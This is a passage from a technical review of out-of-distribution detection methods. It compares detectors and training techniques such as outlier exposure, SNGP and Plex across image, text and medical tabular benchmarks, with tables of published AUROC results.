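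| ID texts | OOD texts | Arora and colleagues | Baran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2 | 83.2 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5 | 75.7 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6 | 85.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1 | 76.0 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8 | 79.5 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9 | 91.6 |

The base model, detector and datasets have the same names in both columns, but the results differ by up to 18 points. On SST-2 against IMDB, the difference is 17 points, about four times the four-point gain Baran and colleagues got by replacing MSP with nearest neighbour, the best of the eight detectors. Random seeds can't explain the gap, since MSP varied by only 1.4 points between them.

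The two SST-2 classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 93.8% and 93.9%, but they were trained differently. Arora and colleagues trained for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.00001. Baran and colleagues used twice that learning rate and trained for up to 100 epochs, stopping after ten epochs without improvement on validation data. Longer training may have made the classifiers more confident on familiar texts than on unfamiliar ones, though neither team tested this.

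The ID test data differed too. Arora and colleagues used the official SST-2 validation set of full sentences, while Baran and colleagues made their own test set of 20,000 texts. Their three splits add up to 68,221 texts, the size of the official training and validation sets combined. Most of the official training set consists of phrases cut from longer sentences, so if they split the combined data at random, many test phrases came from the same sentences as training phrases. The classifier would then be unusually confident on the ID test set, which would raise MSP's AUROC. This could explain part of the gap on SST-2, but not the gap of nearly 18 points on Yelp against IMDB.

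### Do image rankings predict text rankings?

Zhang and colleagues tested the same eight detectors on image classifiers. The table compares the results of their "near" tests with the results on the unseen news classes. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent and the rank among the eight.

| Detector | Unseen news classes | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 80.1 (1) | 90.6 (1) | 71.1 (8) |
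| ViM | 79.9 (2) | 88.7 (2) | 72.1 (7) |
| Energy | 77.6 (3) | 87.6 (4) | 75.9 (4) |
| ReAct | 77.5 (4) | 87.1 (5) | 77.4 (1) |
| GradNorm | 77.2 (5) | 54.9 (8) | 73.0 (6) |
| MSP | 74.2 (6) | 88.0 (3) | 76.0 (3) |
| KL-Matching | 62.9 (7) | 79.2 (6) | 76.6 (2) |
| DICE | 58.2 (8) | 78.3 (7) | 73.1 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With eight detectors and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of detector $i$, it is

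$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{8\,(8^2 - 1)}$$

The news ranking correlates at +0.74 with the CIFAR-10 ranking and at −0.52 with the ImageNet ranking. The two image rankings correlate at −0.36 with each other. These values are new calculations from the two teams' tables, since neither team published this comparison.

The text ranking is closer to one of the image rankings than the two image rankings are to each other. Someone choosing a text detector from the CIFAR-10 results would have picked nearest neighbour, the best of the eight on the headlines, while the ImageNet results would have led them to ReAct, which came fourth, or KL-Matching, which came seventh.

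These correlations are rough. With eight detectors, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the CIFAR-10 result is borderline and the other two are not significant. Ranks also exaggerate small gaps. Only 6.3 points separate first from last on ImageNet, and energy, ReAct and GradNorm are within half a point of one another on the headlines. Averages over OOD datasets hide a lot of variation. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports ImageNet results for KL-Matching that range from 71.4% on the hardest dataset to 90.8% on photographs of plants and animals.

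For easier OOD data, the detectors' rankings on text and images show weak to moderate agreement. The text ranking measures how well each detector, applied to the news classifier, separated headlines from the three review collections. Its correlation with the ranking on the "far" image tests is +0.12 for ImageNet, +0.40 for CIFAR-100 and +0.60 for ImageNet-200.

The number of classes might explain why the results on headlines resemble those on CIFAR-10 more than those on ImageNet, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the news classifier has seven. KL-Matching's performance clearly varies with the number of classes, but it is only one of the eight detectors.

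Two other differences affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation images, while Baran and colleagues copied them. The image classifiers in the table are also convolutional networks, whereas RoBERTa is a transformer. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) note in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many detectors perform worse when moved to another architecture, even if the data are still images. In the ReAct experiments with ImageNet as ID, Mahalanobis distance scored 42.4% on photographs of scenes and 85.0% on textures when the classifier was a ResNet. With a MobileNet, another convolutional network, it scored 86.3% and 33.1%. A low correlation between image and text rankings may therefore have nothing to do with text. A fairer test would compare RoBERTa with a vision transformer and tune the settings the same way for both.

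Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* that the best current practice for images is to test every method on the data at hand. They also combine several scores into one detector, which improved on the individual methods in their image experiments. Combining helps only if the scores carry different information. On text, energy and ReAct are nearly interchangeable, so pairing them would add little. Nearest neighbour and ViM are a more promising pair, because each does best on training texts of a different length.

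## Training the classifier on outliers

None of those eight detectors changes the classifier, so a classifier that assigns high confidence to unfamiliar text will still do so. Outlier exposure retrains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on both images and text in one 2018 paper, so its text results do not depend on settings copied from image experiments.

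### The extra loss term

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when every class has probability $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose a news classifier with three topics receives a cake recipe as an outlier and outputs the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The extra term is −(ln 0.90 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.05)/3 = 2.03. It would be 1.16 at (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), and its minimum is ln 3 = 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal. Its gradient with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1/3$, which is 0.57 for the top class and −0.28 for the other two. A training step on the recipe therefore lowers the top logit and raises the others, so MSP falls towards 1/3.

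This can help even with two classes, where MSP and energy nearly tie, because outlier exposure changes the gap between the logits itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned trained classifiers with outliers for a few epochs. Using outliers from the start of training worked better but took longer. On CIFAR-10, when set to catch 95% of OOD images, the detector wrongly flagged 34.9% of ID images without exposure to outliers, 9.5% after fine-tuning and 6.2% with exposure throughout training.

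The extra term can also replace MSP as the detector score. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5%. With two classes, the term equals $-\frac{1}{2}[\ln p + \ln(1-p)]$, which increases with the top probability $p$, so both scores rank inputs the same way.

### Results on images and text

The outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Those for the text classifiers were sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Each figure in the table is a percentage, averaged over the classifier's eight to ten OOD test sets, all separate from the training outliers. "False alarms" is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images or 90% of OOD texts.

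| ID data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with exposure | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC (questions, 50 classes) | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

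The gains on text are about as large as those on images, but the experiments also used different outlier collections and different values of the weight $\lambda$ (0.5 for images and 1.0 for text). The false-alarm columns aren't comparable between images and text either, because the image detectors had to catch 95% of OOD inputs and the text detectors only 90%, which is easier.

The outlier collection needs the most care. Processing the text outliers to make them more like the in-distribution texts improved detection significantly. Without this step, the network can learn an easy cue that separates the two training collections and ignore everything else. The source of the outlier sentences mattered less, since replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the SST average only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

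An easy cue may still explain part of the TREC result. TREC consists of questions, and most Wikipedia sentences are statements, so a network could do well by giving low confidence to anything that is not a question. The lowest AUROC after exposure was on text from Yahoo! Answers, which fits this explanation, though it was still high at 97.7%.

More seriously, none of the text tests held out classes from the same dataset. The nearest equivalent used newsgroup posts from a different collection, which the 20 Newsgroups classifier trained on outliers detected with an AUROC of 98.7%. Posts in the two collections may differ in length and formatting as well as topic. On images, training on outliers sometimes did very little to improve detection of new classes of the same kind as the training classes. AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and from 61.5%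 to 63.1% for a classifier of places tested on photographs of 69 other kinds of place. It rose more, from 87.9% to 93.3%, for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100.

Likelihood detectors also benefit, though they need different extra loss terms. For PixelCNN++, an image model trained on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used a loss that pushes the likelihoods of outliers below those of ID images. This raised the AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%. For language models, they trained the models to give every possible next token equal probability on outliers. The mean AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for a word-level model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for a character-level model.

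### Whether pretrained classifiers still benefit

The text classifiers in those experiments were small recurrent networks without a pretrained encoder. Pretraining may fix some of the same weaknesses as outlier exposure. In the 2020 experiments on SST-2, BERT Base averaged 88.1% with plain MSP, close to the 89.3% the recurrent network reached on SST with exposure. The OOD test sets only partly overlapped, so the comparison is rough.

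Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, tried the uniform-prediction loss on RoBERTa-base. They made the outliers by altering the training texts:

1. Rank the tokens of a training text by how much attention RoBERTa's first token gives them. These tend to be the words that matter most for the class.
2. Mask the highest-ranked token, then the next, and measure the Mahalanobis distance of the altered text after each step.
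3. Stop once the distance is greater than that of any ordinary training text.
4. During training, fill the masked positions with random words.

In a review such as "a moving, beautifully acted film", the first words removed would probably be "moving" and "beautifully". The remaining text still resembles a film review but has lost most of the evidence for its class.

Using Mahalanobis distance as the score, training with these outliers raised the AUROC for SST-2 against Yelp from 64.6% to 85.7%. It made almost no difference on a version of CLINC150 with 50 training requests per intent (96.8% to 96.9%) or on IMDB reviews edited to reverse their sentiment (60.5% to 61.0%). The edited reviews still belong to one of the two classes, so a low score on them isn't clearly a fault. (The paper's own comparison of losses gives MSP results for ordinary training and Mahalanobis results for the rest. The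 baselines here are the Mahalanobis results from its main tables.)

Training on film reviews with missing words helps RoBERTa detect reviews of businesses, possibly because the extra task makes it keep information that ordinary fine-tuning discards. Telling damaged reviews from intact ones requires information about fluency and word order, which sentiment classification hardly needs.

On images, a few outliers from the OOD classes themselves can substantially improve a pretrained transformer's detection. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports an AUROC of 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from pretraining alone, up from a previous best of 85%. One example image per OOD class raised it to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. Random web images had added 0.3 points on the same pair. The comparison with that result mixes two changes,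 pretraining and better-chosen outliers, but it suggests that a team with a log of requests its assistant could not handle should try training on those before downloading a general collection of outliers.

### Noise, generated text and mixed embeddings

Kim and colleagues made their outliers from ID texts because suitable real ones may be unavailable. Adding noise to ID images is simpler, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before. Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures resembling its training data, were slightly more useful, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training with real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

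Hendrycks and colleagues left text out of this comparison because GANs could not generate it reliably, but large language models can. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write the outliers. They then trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 classifiers to recognise an extra "outlier" class instead of using the uniform-prediction loss.

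The table gives AUROCs in percent. In the first four rows, the ID data are comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. In the last two, the ID data are conversations with an assistant about unethical but non-violent behaviour, labelled harmful or safe. The OOD data in those two rows involve other kinds of harm. "Real outliers" are training texts from the same source as the OOD test texts, so that column shows the performance possible when the OOD source is known in advance.

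| OOD texts | MSP | Energy | Real outliers | Outliers written by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 41.1 | 54.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Programming problems | 78.5 | 82.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | 54.3 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 65.8 | 68.7 | 98.7 | 96.6 |
| Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 72.0 | 65.9 | 94.5 | 84.6 |
| Discrimination and hate speech | 53.6 | 59.0 | 86.4 | 74.4 |

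Training on outliers written by a language model worked much better than either post-hoc score, but it had an advantage because Abbas and colleagues generated separate outliers for each OOD test, using prompts that already reflected the kind of text in that test. In a fairer test, they trained the classifier on outliers imitating ToxiGen and maths problems, then tested it on programming problems. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID texts, the classifier accepted none of the programming problems. This is encouraging, though code is very different from online comments.

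Adding an outlier class can also make the classifier less accurate on ID text. Accuracy on the ID conversations fell from 83.5% to 68.9% when the outliers concerned sexual content, drugs and weapons. A separate detection model avoids this because the original classifier still chooses the class. On toxic comments against SST-2, the separate model let through 8.1% of OOD texts, compared with 10.2% for the combined model at the same threshold.

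In the two post-hoc columns, energy beats MSP by 19 points on SST-2, even though these classifiers have only two classes. Either the mean of the two logits varies more in the Llama 2 classifiers than in RoBERTa, or many of the Llama 2 classifiers' top-class probabilities were so close to 1 that rounding made them equal. The near-tie between energy and MSP in two-class tasks may therefore not extend to every classifier built on a large language model.

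Mixing embeddings avoids having to produce any text. Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, combined the embeddings of two requests with different intents:

$$h_{\text{outlier}} = \theta h_a + (1-\theta) h_b, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1$$

With $\theta = 0.5$, the embeddings (4, 0) and (0, 4) give an outlier at (2, 2). This point doesn't have to be the embedding of any request, so the method works even though text is discrete. The same formula also works on images. Lang and colleagues describe a related image method that samples unlikely points in the embedding space, which proved easier and more effective than generating whole images.

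Zhan and colleagues trained an intent classifier with an extra class for outliers, using both mixtures and real sentences on unrelated subjects. Both kinds helped, but the mixtures helped much more, which the researchers attribute to the mixtures being harder to distinguish from supported requests. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) and *DROID* (2025) later used the same two kinds of outlier. *DROID* reports the most stable results with about 500 of each per epoch.

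Mixtures always lie between known classes, so they provide no examples of outliers beyond those classes. They may also be too easy to recognize by their length. The class means of fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150 are nearly at right angles, so a point halfway between two of them is only about 70% as far from the origin as they are. A classifier could learn to treat short embeddings as outliers, which would help only if real unsupported requests also have short embeddings. Mixtures are less promising with two sentiment classes, because a point between "positive" and "negative" may represent a lukewarm review.

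### How few outliers are enough

A classifier trained to detect outlier images often needs very few examples of them, even though outliers can be almost anything. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated one class at a time as normal and all the others as anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-class network to separate the normal images from random pictures that contained none of the anomaly classes. On ImageNet, 64 random pictures were enough to beat the best earlier methods, which had used tens of thousands. On CIFAR-10, 128 made the network competitive with the best methods that used no outliers.

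Outliers with little variety could also work. A network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars, even when the test contained no beavers. Variety mattered more in the multi-class experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, its AUPR with OOD as the positive group was 78.5%, compared with about 17% by chance. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more classes helped little.

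Ruff and colleagues attribute their result to the multiscale structure of images. A single photograph contains fine textures, edges, parts of objects and whole scenes, so it provides many examples of what is abnormal. To test this explanation, they blurred the outliers, which removes fine detail first. Detection performance on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 dropped quickly, even with slight blurring. On handwritten digits, which have little structure at different scales, a detector that learns a compact region around the normal class worked well at every level of blur.

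The result of the blurring test has another possible explanation. If every outlier is blurred and every normal image is sharp, the network can separate them by sharpness alone and then fail on sharp anomalies. Adding noise to training images created the same kind of shortcut. Blurring the normal images by the same amount would remove the difference in sharpness and give a cleaner test of the multiscale explanation.

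The explanation may also apply to text, which has structure at several levels, from word choice and phrasing to topic and format. One paragraph could be an unusual example at all of them. Ruff and colleagues tested no text, and the evidence from other work is mixed. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, 374 real programming problems were enough to detect others from the same source perfectly, but detecting unknown kinds of text is much harder. For a summarisation model, Hofmann and colleagues found that detection kept improving as the number of outliers rose to 10,000. A direct test would train a text classifier on one topic against 64 random web paragraphs and measure how well it detects other topics.

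### Contrastive training

Contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of related inputs together and pushes others apart, can improve a detector without training on any outliers. Image methods usually create related pairs by augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring the same photograph in two ways. Text has no equally safe equivalent, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a review's meaning. Lang and colleagues describe translating a text into another language and back as one substitute.

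Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, avoid augmentation by using the class labels, so that any two texts with the same label form a related pair. Their most effective version adds two terms to the classification loss. Leaving out constant factors, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i}\lVert h_i - h_p\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{different}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{n \in N_i}\max\left(0,\ \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n\rVert^2\right)$$

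$P_i$ contains the other texts in the training batch with the same label as text $i$, and $N_i$ contains those with a different label. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts that share a label. If $\xi$ is 4, two texts from different classes add a penalty of 1 when their squared distance is 3 and no penalty when it is 9.

With RoBERTa-large and Mahalanobis distance, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts, this loss cut the average share of OOD texts accepted from 7.3% to 1.7%. The more common supervised contrastive loss, which has no such margin, did not help. Even with the margin loss, the AUROC for new classes stayed below 80%.

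Kim and colleagues used the margin loss with and without their altered texts, so the effect of the loss can be separated from the effect of the texts. The figures are AUROCs in percent for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa-base. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Training | CLINC150, 50 requests per intent | SST-2 against Yelp | News, held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
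| Uniform predictions on altered texts | 96.9 | 85.7 | – |
| Margin loss, no outliers | 97.4 | 90.2 | 80.2 |
| Margin loss with altered texts | 97.5 | 92.8 | 81.8 |

Most of the improvement in separating SST-2 sentences from Yelp reviews comes from the margin loss, not the outliers. The outliers matter more at a strict threshold. When 95% of the SST-2 sentences pass, so do 93.5% of the Yelp reviews with ordinary training, 60.2% with the margin loss alone and 36.8% with both. For the held-out news topics, the corresponding figures are 68.7%, 66.2% and 65.5%, so even the best of these methods lets through about two in three headlines on unfamiliar topics.

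## What it takes to call a detector domain-agnostic

Under one definition, a detector is domain-agnostic if it needs only logits or embeddings, because every neural classifier has them. Under the other, it must work in tests on several kinds of data, such as images, text and tables.

A detector can run on a new type of data without working well on it. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran 17 post-hoc detectors on classifiers that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They chose post-hoc detectors partly because these "can be applied to any medical tabular dataset without limitations". All 17 ran, but with a simple feed-forward network trained on one database, MSP had an AUROC of 13.4% for detecting patients from another database, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

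### What construction guarantees

A detector that can run on any classifier gives every input a score, but that score may not separate ID inputs from OOD ones. For example, the logit of the first class in the list can be computed for any classifier, but nobody would expect it to detect OOD inputs.

A more careful argument for calling a detector such as Mahalanobis distance domain-agnostic is that it works on any embeddings with the right geometry, whatever the inputs were. But that geometry depends on the encoder, its training and its data. On CLINC150, the embeddings from fine-tuned RoBERTa had the right geometry, while those from a convolutional network did not.

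Many of the detectors' failures outside images trace back to an assumption that the standard image benchmarks satisfy and other data do not.

| Assumption | Detectors that depend on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly altered input is still a valid input | ODIN | text, because tokens are discrete |
| Activations are never negative | DICE, probably | RoBERTa embeddings |
| Unfamiliar inputs cause very large activations | ReAct | RoBERTa, perhaps because of layer normalisation |
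| The classifier has many classes | KL-Matching, and energy if it is to beat MSP | sentiment classification |
| Training examples outnumber embedding dimensions | Mahalanobis distance | new assistants with few requests per intent |
| All inputs have the same size | whole-input likelihood | text |
| Input values stay within a fixed range | MSP and energy | tables |

The rows about classes and training examples aren't really about modality, since someone could build a two-class image benchmark with 30 pictures. The usual image benchmarks have at least ten classes and thousands of pictures, so the detectors' dependence on these numbers went unnoticed until people tried other data.

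Tabular data can violate the assumption that inputs stay within a fixed range. A pixel has a maximum brightness, but a column in a table can contain any number, and entering grams instead of kilograms makes a value a thousand times too large. Azizmalayeri and colleagues imitated such errors by multiplying one feature of each patient's record by 10, 100 or 1,000. With a feed-forward network trained on eICU, one of their two databases, MSP's AUROC fell from 40.5% to 27.1% to 14.2% as the multiplier increased, while that of Mahalanobis distance rose from 68.5% to 82.8% to 89.2%. Networks of this kind tend to become more confident far from their training data because very large inputs produce very large gaps between the logits. With a transformer trained on the same records, MSP's AUROC instead rose from 50.9% to 71.3%.

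### Why more image datasets are not a substitute

The rankings of eight detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet correlated at −0.36, so it is worth testing on several image datasets. But a new image dataset mainly changes the pictures and the number of classes. The classifier is usually still a convolutional network with ReLU activations, trained on randomly cropped and flipped pictures of one fixed size, and researchers choose the detector's settings on other images or on random pixels. If a detector depends on any of these conditions, its results will be misleading in the same way on every image dataset.

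A standard formula shows how little the extra datasets can add. If $n$ results all correlate with one another at $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, ten image datasets are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. Nobody has measured the right value of $\rho$ for OOD detectors, and it surely varies, but any constant value above zero puts a ceiling of $1/\rho$ on what more datasets of the same kind can contribute.

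Web photographs are also only one kind of image. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that large pretrained image models tended to be less reliable on satellite images and microscope slides of tissue, which look unlike the photographs used for pretraining.

Testing a detector on a second modality is a good test of whether it generalizes, but it makes the cause of a failure hard to identify because many things change at once. When DICE fails on RoBERTa, the cause could be the text, the transformer architecture or the settings copied from the image experiments.

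### Methods tested on more than one modality

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech in the paper that introduced it. Researchers have tested outlier exposure on images and text, and likelihood ratios on images, DNA and dialogue. Two later methods, SNGP and Plex, are more ambitious because they change the classifier itself and have results across modalities.

SNGP stands for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, designed it so that a classifier becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training data. It makes two changes:

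1. **Spectral normalisation** limits how much each hidden layer can stretch a vector. In a network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, this also stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same embedding.
2. **A Gaussian process layer** replaces the final linear layer and gives the logits a variance as well as a value. A high variance pulls the class probabilities towards equality, so MSP falls.

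The variance is $\Phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma\, \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is a vector of features computed from the embedding. Adding a weighted sum over the training examples to the identity matrix and inverting the result gives $\hat\Sigma$. If the training examples contribute 99 in some direction, the variance there is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01, and it is 1 in any direction where they contribute nothing.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, when nothing is known about OOD inputs, predicting equal probability for every class best limits the worst case. Outlier exposure trains a model towards the same prediction, but it needs outliers to train on and SNGP doesn't.

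The first SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), included a test on text from CLINC150. The later version added a test on DNA. The table gives the later version's AUROCs in percent. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| ID data and classifier | OOD data | Ordinary network | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
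|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | house numbers | 94.6 | 96.0 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | house numbers | 79.9 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| CLINC150, BERT-base | unsupported requests | 89.7 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Bacterial DNA, convolutional network | later-discovered bacteria | 64.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |

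SNGP beat the ordinary network in every row, which is better cross-modality evidence than most detectors have. Its largest gain, on CLINC150, is the least certain. The ordinary BERT scored only 89.7%, while Ren, Fort and colleagues got 97.0% from a fine-tuned BERT with plain MSP, slightly more than SNGP's 96.9%. Much of SNGP's gain on text could therefore come from a weak baseline, although the two experiments may differ in training and test set.

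How much each part contributed also depended on the modality. Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer changed AUROC on the four image tests by −0.4 to +1.1 points, within the variation between runs. It added 2.8 points on CLINC150 and 1.8 on DNA, so someone who had tested only on images might reasonably have dropped a component that helped elsewhere.

SNGP needs retuning for each dataset. Liu and colleagues recommend searching over two settings, the limit on stretching and the scale of the Gaussian process, and leaving the rest at their defaults. The suitable limit is 6 for the Wide ResNet but between 0.95 and 1 for the dense layers of a transformer. A limit of 6 would have had almost no effect on BERT. In every case, though, the rule is to choose the smallest limit that preserves accuracy on ID validation data. This rule needs no OOD examples, so a practitioner could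 follow it on a new modality.

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with fewer methods on text and DNA than on images, because they found no well-tested implementations of the other single-network methods for those modalities. The text and DNA comparisons included only deep ensembles, partial versions of SNGP, and MC Dropout, which averages several runs of one network with random units switched off. One of the omitted methods, IsoMax+, had scored 91.8% to SNGP's 90.2% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data.

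Plex is closer to a family of methods than to a single method. Tran and colleagues built an image version and a text version from large pretrained transformers and tested them on 40 datasets. Both versions use an efficient form of ensembling, but their final layers differ. The image version has a heteroscedastic layer, which models how noisy the labels are for each input, and the text version has a Gaussian process layer like SNGP's. The image version uses MSP as its detector score, while the text version uses average entropy because it predicts three labels in sequence for each request.

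The heteroscedastic layer shows why the recipe had to change. Adding it during fine-tuning raised AUROC from 92.9% to 94.8% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but did not help on the other four image tests. For text, Tran and colleagues used about 260 intents from three collections of assistant requests, and the same layer lowered AUROC from 87.7% to 85.4% for unseen intents from familiar subject areas.

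The full version of Plex for text scored 89.0% on those unseen intents, better than the unmodified model but below MC Dropout's 91.7%. So Plex supports the claim that ensembling and a better final layer can help in both modalities, but not that a particular final layer can be carried over from images to text.

### Whether the leaders on text also lead on tables

The medical benchmark includes the same eight detectors that Baran and colleagues tested on text, which allows a direct comparison. Predicting death is a two-class task, so the closest text result is the average over the six pairs of review collections. Each medical column in the table names the ID database, and the other database supplies the OOD patients. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

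| Detector | Reviews, RoBERTa | eICU, transformer | MIMIC-IV, transformer | MIMIC-IV, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 92.3 | 85.5 | 92.0 | 65.4 |
| ViM | 91.2 | 85.5 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| MSP | 81.9 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| ReAct | 81.7 | 73.9 | 64.0 | 74.3 |
| Energy | 81.3 | 74.1 | 64.4 | 14.4 |
| GradNorm | 72.2 | 69.5 | 66.4 | 12.7 |
| KL-Matching | 49.7 | 52.0 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
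| DICE | 47.8 | 74.3 | 77.7 | 14.7 |
| Mahalanobis | not tested | 84.1 | 94.2 | 98.9 |

Nearest neighbour and ViM take the top two places among the eight detectors on both databases when the model is a transformer, as they do on reviews. The order of the other six is much less stable. For example, DICE ranks last on reviews but third on MIMIC-IV. The rank correlation with the reviews, calculated here from the published figures, is +0.67 for eICU and +0.21 for MIMIC-IV.

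KL-Matching penalises inputs on which the classifier is very confident. This hurt it on reviews but helped on MIMIC-IV with the feed-forward network. There, the network was overconfident on the out-of-distribution inputs, so KL-Matching scored 79.5% and MSP 13.4%.

The prediction that temperature scaling cannot change the ranking in two-class tasks did carry over. The AUROC of temperature scaling stayed within 0.1 points of MSP's in all six tests between the two databases. Conclusions that follow from a formula alone are domain-agnostic, unlike conclusions about which inputs get high scores.

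The medical benchmark provides little evidence about subtler shifts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also split each database by age, with patients over 70 as ID, and every detector performed close to chance. But younger patients have the same two possible outcomes, so this is a background shift, and a detector may be correct to accept them.

*CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of shift more carefully. It compares 17 detectors on 14 tables in which every row comes from an entity, such as a person, a course or a period of time. A detector should accept rows from a new entity if their class is known, and reject rows from an unknown class. The classifier is TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

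Wu and colleagues ran each test twice with the same OOD rows, first with ID rows from familiar entities and then with ID rows from new ones. The figures are mean AUROCs in percent.

| Detector | ID rows from familiar entities | ID rows from new entities |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.6 | 56.6 |
| Energy | 67.7 | 58.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, original columns | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Mahalanobis, original columns | 73.8 | 71.2 |
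| Nearest neighbour, embeddings | 83.8 | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| CCD | 86.5 | 81.8 |

Distance-based detectors again beat MSP and energy on average, as they usually do on text, but the best kind of distance depends on the test. Embeddings help when the entities are familiar but lose most of their advantage when the entities are new, because rows from a new entity also look unusual. Despite its lower average, MSP was the best of all 17 detectors on two tables, though it scored only 13.1% on its worst.

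Text benchmarks could easily have the same flaw. A random split of product reviews puts the same authors and shops in the training and test sets, so the benchmark never tests whether a detector accepts a familiar kind of review from an unfamiliar writer.

Wu and colleagues' method, CCD, handles new entities using only in-distribution data. It removes one group of entities from the context, scores their rows against the remaining ones, and repeats this for the other groups to estimate what scores to expect from known classes in new entities. CCD then judges a new row against those scores, combining three distances with the classifier's confidence. The distance part should also work for text, since leaving out some authors and recomputing distances requires no retraining if the encoder is frozen. But CCD has been tested only on tables, so it is too early to call it domain-agnostic.

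Distance-based detectors have the best record on text and tabular data, though some did badly on the harder ImageNet tests and on bacterial DNA.

### Limits on any detector

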